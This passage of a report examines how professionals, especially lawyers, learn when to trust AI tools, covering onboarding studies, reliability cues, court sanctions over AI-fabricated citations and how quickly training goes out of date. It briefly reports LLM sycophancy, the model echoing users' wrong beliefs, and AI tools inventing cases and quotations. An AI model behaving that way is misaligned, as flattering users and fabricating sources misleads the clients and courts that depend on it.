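A teacher could show learners the kinds of cases on which a system errs, instead of warning them how often it errs. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing those cases in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021). They call the training "onboarding" because it happens before a person starts using the system, and their explicit aim is to give people an accurate mental model.

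The method depends on a simple theory of how people learn from examples:

1. Before training, a person has a default rule for when to rely on the AI, such as "always".
2. The teacher shows her a case from the kind of work she will do. She makes her own prediction and then gets feedback.
3. She applies the lesson to cases similar to that example and keeps her default rule for everything else.
4. An algorithm picks the example that would improve her decisions most, then the one that would add most to the first, and so on until the time runs out.

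Suppose a lawyer's research tool gets 35% of court-procedure answers and 5% of document summaries wrong. An error costs $500 and a check costs $125, so checking saves money only when the error rate is above 25%. The lawyer expects a 20% error rate on everything, so she checks nothing. A training example that teaches her to check procedure answers saves an average of $50 on each, or $5,000 over 100 answers. An example showing that the summaries are usually right saves nothing, because she already accepts them.

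Suppose she also asks the tool 20 immigration questions, a type it gets wrong 60% of the time. Teaching her to check those answers saves $175 per question, or $3,500 in all. The algorithm would therefore put procedure first and immigration second, and leave out the summaries. A course designer who instead picked the most embarrassing mistakes might spend the hour on failures that rarely occur or that every lawyer already knows about.

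Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on paid online workers. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an onboarding scheme of this kind that improved performance by 5% on questions about a passage of text. In that test, the AI was synthetic and participants had to work out and describe its weak areas themselves. The newer method learns rules about where to rely on the AI and writes them in ordinary language for learners. It also gives them a card describing how both people and the AI perform. Written descriptions of this kind also helped people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*.

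A 5% gain is modest, and it came under favourable conditions, since a synthetic AI can have clearly defined weak areas. An LLM's failures are harder to teach. Some occur on only a few versions of what looks like the same question, so a learner who sees one failure and avoids similar cases will reject good answers and miss other bad ones. The method also requires measuring the tool's error rates on each kind of work, which few law firms or hospitals have done.

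Knowing about a specific failure can also help by letting people change what the system produces. LLMs tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after a lesson on either general prompting or prompting to counter sycophancy.

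The AI's advice improved after the training because it copied people's wrong rankings less. But errors that users had introduced into the conversation still appeared in the advice, and Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough by themselves. As in Pakistan, everyone had some kind of training, so practice could also explain part of the improvement.

### Showing reliability at the moment of use

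A system can show how reliable it is alongside each answer, so that people don't have to rely on what they remember from a course. Qazi and colleagues tested this idea in June 2026 with 72 trained doctors. One group saw the model's advice with a cue that gave the model's baseline accuracy and a separate rating of how accurate the advice was for that case. The other group saw only the advice.

Of that cue's two parts, the baseline accuracy can improve a doctor's calibration, as the "20% wrong" message was meant to do. The rating of the advice on each case can improve her discrimination, because it varies from case to case. Since doctors saw both parts or neither, the design can't separate their effects. It also has no untrained group, so it tests what a cue adds to a course but not whether a cue could replace one.

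A made-up example shows how useful each kind of help could be. The lawyer's tool has given her 100 summaries, 5 of them wrong, and 100 procedure answers, 35 of them wrong. She has time to check 40 of the 200.

| What she has | Which answers she checks | Wrong answers she finds, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general caution | 40 at random | 8 |
| A lesson on where the tool fails | 40 procedure answers | 14 |
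| A warning flag on doubtful answers | The 32 flagged answers and 8 others at random | about 17 |

The flag in this example is about as good as the internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.77. A flag that good could mark roughly 16 of the 40 wrong answers, along with 16 of the 160 right ones. A better flag would outperform the lesson by more, and a poor one would do worse than the lesson. If the lawyer had both the flag and the lesson, she could check the flagged procedure answers first.

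More than half of the wrong answers get through even with the flag. If errors are serious enough that checking is worthwhile when only 1% of answers are wrong, she should check every answer rather than choose 40, because about 14% of the unflagged ones are still wrong. Cues and lessons about weak spots are useful when checking everything would take more effort than it's worth.

A lawyer can forget a lesson in six months, but she sees the flag every time she uses the tool, an advantage that the table leaves out. The phishing warnings had the same advantage. But some bad answers won't be flagged, and a lawyer who is used to the flag may assume that somebody has checked any answer without one. Training could help here, because one sentence is enough to tell her that unflagged answers haven't been checked.

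## Fabricated citations in court filings

Court records show how some professionals use AI when real clients depend on the work. When a lawyer cites an invented case and someone notices, the judge often demands an explanation. In the resulting decision, the judge may state which tool the lawyer used, who was responsible for checking the output, and what training the lawyer had already had. Because these decisions cover only errors that someone caught, they are poor evidence of how often lawyers err. They also leave out lawyers who found the fake citation before filing.

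### What the count can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has collected such decisions since April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

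eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the count rose from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. It argues that better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. I don't find this convincing. Few people go back and check the citations in closed cases, so better detection would mostly turn up recent cases.

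Neither trend gives an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, not all fake citations or all uses of AI in filings. Calculating a rate would require the number of filings prepared with AI, which no court counts. Researchers can audit scientific papers properly because they can check every reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports checking 111 million references and conservatively estimates that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, and courts may do no better.

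AI use in filings has also grown. A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California, described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, found AI-generated text in about one in five federal complaints by people suing without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written, excluding those on standard forms, had a median citation density 51% higher than complaints from before LLMs, which gives each one more chances to include a fabricated citation.

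Growing AI use and better detection both raise the number of cases found, so the rise in 2025 doesn't show that lawyers became more careless. Cases fell in 2026 despite both, which suggests that fabricated citations became rarer per AI-assisted filing. If AI use grew by 20% between the first and third quarters while cases fell by 19%, the rate fell by about a third.

Some of the fall may be an artefact, though. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Two more weeks at the first-quarter pace would have added fewer than 80, so Charlotin probably found many of the others later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too as he finds more cases. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about an error that no longer surprises them.

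Many of the cases involve people who represent themselves and have no training requirement to meet, so the overall total is poor evidence about the effect of training mandates. In February 2026 a federal appeals court put the number of cases involving American lawyers at 239 (Elrod 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*).

### What the lawyers believed

Whether a course could have prevented such an error depends on whether the lawyer misunderstood the tool or knew the risk and didn't check.

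The clearest example of a lawyer who knew the risks of using AI is a Mississippi case. *Lazy and Sanctioned* (Langham, 2025) recounts that in March 2025 an opposing lawyer found discrepancies in a filing by a junior lawyer, who had not checked the output of an AI tool. She and her firm's two partners then took a course on the ethics of using AI, and the firm adopted a policy on it. She broke the policy by using Grok, a general chatbot, to draft a brief in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*. She didn't read the cases it cited, and later told the judge she had been lazy. One of the cases did not exist, and the brief misrepresented others. When the firm reviewed its filings, it found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations.

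Nothing in that account suggests she was wrong about the tool. Her supervising partner knew what had happened in March but still assumed the citations were correct, so he was wrong about his colleague. Judge Sharion Aycock reasoned that a fine would not deter lawyers who had already attended AI training. She removed all three from the case and ordered them to audit every substantive filing the junior lawyer had signed.

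In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer who taught others about AI filed a brief containing invented citations and quotations. His opponents pointed them out in January 2026, and he filed a correction the next day, but the judge found that it only removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements of law (Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). For example, the corrected brief still cited a real decision for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have personal stakes aligned with their companies, but that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea.

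Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of the AI search tool he had used. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed without verifying the authorities himself. More than 200 employees of the firm had completed its AI ethics training. The judge fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards, and decided that another course would be redundant because the lawyer had taken several and led training himself. The training helped the firm legally even though it hadn't prevented the error, which gives other firms a reason to buy courses whether or not they work.

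In *Fletcher*, it is hard to tell what the lawyer believed. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in her brief. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the judges asked directly. Two of the sources she then named were AI products for lawyers, so she may have trusted a specialist tool. The judges found her account misleading, concluded that she had checked nothing, and fined her $2,500.

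Lawyers could easily make the mistake of trusting specialist legal tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) summarises a study by Stanford and Yale researchers in which research tools from the two main legal publishers hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more often, and the figures are too old to describe current products. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyers and self-represented people whom courts caught were most often using general chatbots, but that may only reflect which tools people use most.

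Some lawyers may not realise that they are reading AI output. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer in a web search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

All of this evidence comes from people explaining themselves to a judge, and they look better if they say they didn't know than if they admit they didn't care. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had made false and misleading statements to the court about his use of AI. An admission of laziness is more believable because it doesn't help the lawyer.

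| What went wrong | Possible example | Remedy that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lawyer didn't know the text came from AI, or that AI invents cases | The British prosecutor | A short lesson |
| The lawyer trusted a specialist legal product | The lawyer in *Fletcher* | Measured error rates for that product |
| The lawyer thought a colleague had checked | The Delaware lawyer; the supervising partner in *Billups* | A rule that whoever signs must check |
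| The lawyer knew the risk and didn't check | The junior lawyer in *Billups* | Supervision, automatic citation checks, penalties |

### Courses as a sanction

Judges often order a course. A federal judge in Louisiana imposed a $1,000 fine and ordered one hour of training on generative AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A Louisiana state appeal court required three hours in a decision by Judge Marcel. A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course, prove she attended, and set up clear procedures at her firm (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026)). The procedures could also catch errors by colleagues who never take the course.

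In December 2025, Judge Aycock also ordered a lawyer whose filings contained fabricated citations to pay over $20,000 and take a course on AI hallucinations (Bloomberg Law, *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps*, 2025). In another of her cases, lawyers on both sides had filed invented citations. She fined the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each (ABA Journal, *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*) and ordered one of them to take a course on AI and prove attendance (News From The States). The two local lawyers had signed the briefs without reviewing them and didn't know that their co-counsel had used AI, so a lesson on hallucinations would not have addressed their mistake.

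In Alabama, three lawyers from a large firm filed five citations that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Anna Manasco removed the lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, saying that modest fines were not enough (ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*).

Nobody seems to have followed these lawyers to see whether a course, a fine or a public reprimand changed how they work. The little evidence that exists is discouraging. The junior lawyer in *Billups* took a course and then filed more invented law. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. After the other side pointed this out, later filings, including a reply brief that acknowledged "a serious error", added more, bringing the total to 23.

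We would expect to hear about these cases, since judges have no reason to write orders about lawyers who reform. Even apparent repeat offences can mislead. Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports that a Mississippi judge found earlier sanctions sufficient for separate AI errors in a different case, because both sets of errors dated from around the same time. The separate errors are therefore not evidence of behaviour after the sanction. Repeating an audit like the one in *Billups* a year later on the same lawyer's new filings would give much better evidence, because it would count the sound citations as well as the fakes.

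### The case for a duty to check

A duty to verify citations works even if the lawyer misjudges how reliable her AI tool is. If she opens every case she cites, she will find the invented ones however often she thinks the tool makes them up, and even if its developer recently replaced the model.

Checking citations is also cheap, and it settles whether each case exists. Looking up a case takes perhaps two minutes, or $10 of the time of a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, so 30 citations take an hour. Against a $2,500 fine, the check pays for itself if the tool invents more than one citation in 250, before counting any harm to the client. Quotations are almost as easy to check, because the lawyer can search the source for the words. That would have exposed all 16 fabricated quotations in *Fletcher*.

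Lawyers owed most of this work to their clients and courts before LLMs existed. The *Fletcher* judges recount that their court once considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that the existing rules, which make lawyers responsible for what they sign, were enough.

The duty also puts the burden on the person who can most easily avoid the error. A judge quoted in the *Billups* order observed that a fake brief takes far longer to answer than to create, since the opponent and the court must look up everything in it. The duty matters more as tools improve. If a tool invents one citation in a thousand, skipping the check on a citation costs the lawyer an average of $2.50 in fines, even if courts catch every fake. A lawyer who cares only about fines will therefore stop checking, though the client and the court would still want her to check.

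Finally, a judge can enforce the duty to check citations without finding out what anyone believed. All the lawyers in these cases broke that duty, but several had also had training, so their failures count against courses at least as much as against the duty. The records also don't show how many lawyers checked, found a fake and deleted it.

### Where checking means redoing the work

The duty is weaker when a check is more than a lookup.

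| Possible error | How to check | Does a clean result settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | Look it up | Yes |
| The quotation isn't in the case | Search the text | Yes |
| The case doesn't support the point | Read the decision | Usually, though lawyers can disagree |
| The brief leaves out an important case or argument | Research the question again | Never completely |

Lawyers already get into trouble for errors in the third row. The *Fletcher* judges wrote that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it doesn't hold will pass an automated citation search and perhaps a quick skim. The Delaware lawyer insisted that his authorities were real, but he needed to read them. A duty to verify can still cover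 this kind of error if it requires reading each case, but the check then takes perhaps half an hour instead of two minutes.

Omissions are harder to catch, because every other check starts from something on the page. A lawyer can open each case in a memo and confirm each quotation without learning that the tool missed last month's decision against her client. To rule that out, she has to do the research herself, and then the tool has saved her very little work. In practice she will redo only part of the research, and has to choose which part.

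Suppose a memo covers six issues and researching one afresh takes an hour. The tool misses an important authority 20% of the time on the issue that depends on recent local decisions, and 2% of the time on each of the other five. On average, a lawyer with one hour who picks an issue at random will catch a sixth of the omissions, while one who knows where the tool is weak and checks that issue will catch two thirds. Both could say that they took reasonable steps to verify the memo, but the second catches more because of an accurate mental model of the tool, which the duty to verify was meant to make unnecessary.

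Defenders of the duty make the good point that spotting a gap takes knowledge of the law more than knowledge of the tool. An experienced employment lawyer will notice that a memo on dismissal omits the leading case, whoever drafted it. This holds in her own field, but not when she uses the tool to work outside it.

Litigation provides a second safeguard because the other side has a strong incentive to find an adverse case that the brief ignored. But the other side has no reason to mention the best argument that the brief failed to make. If the tool and the lawyer both missed that argument, the client may lose without anyone noticing a mistake, and there will be no court order for Charlotin to record.

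## How fast course content goes out of date

A lawyer who knows where her research tool is weak can catch more of its omissions than one who has to guess. But her training covered a particular version of the tool, which the developer may have replaced since. How long her knowledge stays accurate depends on how quickly AI systems change and how old the lesson already was when she took it.

### Growth over one training cycle

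The best-known measure of the pace of change is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, and the agent may finish much faster than a person.

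According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent growth seems to have been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

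If a professional trains every *T* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows between courses by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

The exponent is the number of doublings in a cycle. For a 24-month cycle like New Jersey's, that is about 3.4 (24/7) if the doubling time is seven months and six (24/4) if it is four months.

| Time between courses | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
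| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

Small errors in *d* matter because it is in the exponent. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a 10% error in a four-month doubling time would turn the 64-fold growth into anything from 44-fold to 102-fold. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error doesn't affect the formula if it shifts every model's horizon by the same factor.

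### Why 64-fold growth doesn't mean 64 times fewer errors

METR chose tasks with clear goals that a computer can mark, and few legal or medical tasks are like that, so the time horizon should not be read as the error rate on any professional task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Even on METR's own tasks, failure rates fall much more slowly than the time horizon grows. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks of one length and on 80% of tasks a fifth as long. If METR's type of curve keeps the same shape, an 11-fold longer horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 8, and a 64-fold longer one by about 36. A task that the agent used to fail half the time would then fail about 11% of the time with the 11-fold increase and about 3% with the 64-fold increase.

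The same growth factor can also represent a large or a small improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

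A horizon also doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who expected a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks would be right on average but wouldn't know which ones to give it.

Progress may also be slower on work that is harder to mark. Newsroom America reports that METR's update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long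 as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if legal and medical work is more like the messy work inside those companies than like METR's tasks, courses will go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

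### The age of the evidence

Course designers who want to teach how well AI does professional work usually have to rely on published studies, which often test old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, and measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a record, if any, to publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only about 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept testing the same ones.

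Randomised trials, which give the best evidence on whether a tool helps its users, were especially far behind. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Only half of the trials that named a model identified the version, so readers often can't tell exactly which system a trial tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the researchers' choice of model more than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of trials evaluated a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and that trials of families still in development were no older than other studies of those families. I think this understates the role of time. If researchers started a trial with GPT-3.5 when it was current and took two years to publish, they would be counted as having chosen a discontinued model. The comparison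 with other studies also includes only 22 trials of current families.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had withdrawn the model by publication or was due to withdraw it within two years. Only 3% were of models already withdrawn at publication, so course designers could usually still rerun a new study's test if they acted quickly.

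Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies from a range of fields. In 35 of them, the developer of at least one tested model family had released a successor by the time the study appeared, and only three clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so these proportions may not hold for research in general.

The largest count, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covered 18,574 papers in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields. On Epoch AI's capability index, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, a gap about a third larger than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about four points a year. Most papers don't give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing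 took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A course designer who reads only the abstract may therefore put "AI is poor at diagnosis" on a slide when the study tested one old model. They acknowledge that the conclusion may still be true of newer systems, but the study can't show that.

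Time spent preparing and repeating a course adds to the lag. Suppose a teacher bases a class on the median trial, with its 21-month-old model, and takes three months to write the class and get it approved. The class describes a two-year-old model on its first day. A lawyer who takes it and doesn't train again for two years ends up relying on information about a four-year-old model. At the slower, seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 116-fold over those four years.

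### How a better system can make a team worse

Outdated beliefs about an AI system can be unsafe even when the system has improved. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows this with the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

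They tested this with paid online workers in a game. Workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pay to have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing overall. Always accepting Marvin's answer also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning when it was wrong. Its errors depended on visible features of the objects. For example, it might be wrong on every blue square.

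After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for two groups of workers and left it unchanged for a third. One group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. The other group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it used to get right. Compared with workers who had no update, those with the compatible update did better, and those with the incompatible update did worse because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

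A worker who has learned the old rule perfectly accepts 80 right answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among the answers she trusts. If she doesn't adapt, she then accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether retraining real prediction systems on more data introduced new errors, using data on repeat offending, hospital deaths and loan defaults. Of the cases that the old version had got right, the new version got between 40% and 76% right, depending on the data and the type of model. The old versions had learned from only 200 examples, compared with 5,000 for the new ones, so commercial updates probably disrupt less. The researchers found that developers could avoid some new errors, with little loss of accuracy, by penalising them during training. A law firm can't do this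 and has to use whatever version the developer releases.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an LLM. LLM users might adapt more slowly than the workers did, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule and the game revealed every mistake immediately.

The lawyer with 100 document summaries and 100 procedure answers would have the same problem. Suppose she has time to check 40 answers, and her course taught her to check procedure answers first. Her tool gets 5 summaries and 35 procedure answers wrong, so it is 80% accurate. After an update, it gets 25 summaries and 5 procedure answers wrong, so it is 85% accurate.

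| What guides her checks | Errors found before the update (of 40) | Errors found after it (of 30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General caution (40 answers at random) | 8 | 6 |
| The original lesson (40 procedure answers) | 14 | 2 |
| An up-to-date lesson | 14 | 10 |

If she follows the original lesson, she misses 26 errors before the update and 28 after it, even though the updated tool makes fewer mistakes. If she had been told only to be careful, she would have missed 32 before the update and 24 after it.

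### Which lessons last

The example depends on the tool's weak spot moving. If the weak spot had stayed in court procedure, the original lesson would still have worked well, so it matters how often errors stay in the same place from one version to the next.

An AI product's error rate can change quickly, even when its name stays the same. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. A teacher who measured the rate in spring would have been teaching the wrong figure by summer. Rates can also improve. According to Iacono, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions like those its users ask.

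There is less evidence on specific weak spots, but it suggests that they change too. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put meaningless words in front of benchmark questions, performance dropped on different questions for different models. They compared different models, though, and successive versions of one model may have more in common. A newer model also won't necessarily do better at a particular job. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models scored higher on average, but that models released in the same period still differed a great deal.

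Some broad patterns have lasted much longer. METR's researchers found in March 2025 that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in November 2026 the newest models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports a plausible reason, which is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easier where a computer can check the answer. A lawyer could therefore learn a fairly durable rule, to be more careful when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

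| What a course teaches | How it is likely to age | Basis for this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool's error rate on a task | Fast | GPT-4's rate changed within three months |
| A list of a tool's weak spots | Fast, though nobody knows how fast for LLMs | Weak spots differ between models, and retrained prediction systems make new errors |
| AI performance is uneven on similar-looking tasks | Slowly | GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025 both showed it |
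| Wrong answers can read as well as right ones | Probably slowly | Plausible, but studies have mostly tested older models |
| How to check a citation or quotation | Hardly at all | The check doesn't depend on the model |

Iacono proposes a similar ordering for research findings. He expects claims about what current systems can do to age fastest, findings about people and institutions to age more slowly, and findings about error patterns to age at varying rates. He hasn't tested this ordering.

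### Outdated distrust and rarer errors

When systems improve, a course that was accurate when it was taught can leave people too cautious. Suppose a course teaches a lawyer that her tool gets 20% of summaries wrong, and an update then cuts the rate to 2%. If an error costs $500 and a check costs $50, checking pays only when the error rate is above 10%. If she keeps checking every summary, she loses an average of $40 on each.

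Outdated distrust could also spread from one task to others. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about an AI carried over between tasks, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people form one overall view of an AI from their early impressions. A lesson on invented citations might therefore make a lawyer wary of a tool's summaries too, and she might stay wary after the developer fixed the citations. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users the system's reliability separately for each kind of task. However, their participants used a simulated AI and took no course.

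As a tool improves, its remaining errors also become harder to learn about from experience. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a lawyer needs to check 59 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, which takes about six weeks at ten checks a week. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, she needs to check 598, which takes more than a year.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a model family is superseded every six to nine months. A lawyer who checks 260 answers in six months has a 95% chance of seeing an error only if the error rate is above about 1.1%. If a check costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, checking breaks even at an error rate of 1%, so she can barely tell from her own checks whether checking is worthwhile before the tool changes. A firm could do much better by pooling results, since 50 lawyers checking at that pace would cover 13,000 answers in that time.

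### Are general principles enough?

One response is to leave out material that goes out of date quickly. A teacher can explain that AI performance is uneven and that wrong answers can be fluent, and train people to check their work. None of this needs rewriting when a developer releases a new model, although people will still forget some of it.

This works well where the right action doesn't depend on the tool, such as opening every cited case. General habits can also help with judgement, as the routine the French pupils practised in their workshop seems to have done. But principles that amount to a warning have had mixed results. The text on ChatGPT's limitations made the Estonian pupils warier of correct recommendations but did not clearly protect them from wrong ones, and the general warning in Vicente and Matute's experiments only partly offset the harm from a faulty AI.

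The example of the lawyer with time for 40 checks shows when specific lessons are worth the risk of going out of date. Suppose the improved tool makes 30 errors, 25 of them in one kind of work. A lawyer taught general caution finds 6 of them. A lawyer taught a specific weak spot finds 10 if it has stayed the same and 2 if it has moved. If *q* is the probability that it has stayed the same, the second lawyer finds 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) errors on average, which is more than 6 only if *q* is above one half. So a course should include a list of weak spots only if the list is more likely than not to still be correct when people use it. A firm that tests its own tool shortly before the class can be much more confident of that than a teacher working from a trial of a 21-month-old model.

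A course could also teach people to measure a tool's errors by checking a sample of its answers against the sources and counting the mistakes by type of work. The method stays valid when the results go out of date, and a lawyer can repeat it after an update if she has the time and knows the tool has changed.

No study in this report has compared these approaches across a change of model. Researchers could do so by adapting Marvin's game. They could teach some professionals general principles, others a tool's current weak spots and others how to test the tool, then replace the model halfway through and measure whether each group still checked the answers that needed checking.

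## Rules that require retraining when equipment changes

Other professions already require training when their equipment changes. American airline pilots must train when they move to a version of an aircraft that differs enough from the one they know. American radiologists must train before they read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) made in a new way. Both groups also train at regular intervals.

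### How aviation decides that a change needs training

An American pilot needs a type rating to captain a jet or any large aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the rating as a permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate, earned by completing training and a test. Airline pilots must also complete recurrent training and proficiency checks, in which an examiner assesses their knowledge and skill. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot who misses either becomes unqualified and has to requalify.

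An aircraft type can include several versions, and pilots moving between them need "differences training" if the FAA finds it necessary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Differences training and related aircraft differences training* requires the course to cover everything in the initial training for the aircraft, except parts the FAA finds unnecessary.

The manufacturer usually proposes how much training a new version needs, and a board of FAA staff evaluates the proposal:

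1. The manufacturer picks an earlier version for comparison, lists the differences and proposes training to cover them.
2. Where the differences could affect handling, pilots fly the new version so that the board can compare the two.
3. Pilots chosen by the board take the proposed training, and the board tests whether they can then fly the new version properly.
4. If the training proves inadequate, the board can require a more demanding kind.
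5. The board publishes the minimum, which airlines use to design their courses. It can revise the minimum if experience in service shows a need.

The board grades training and checking separately, on a scale from A to E.

| Level | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Reading, such as revised manual pages | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | A check on the particular task or system |
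| C | Practice on a device that reproduces individual systems | A check on such a device |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | A check of the differences, in realistic scenarios |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft | Normally a full proficiency check |

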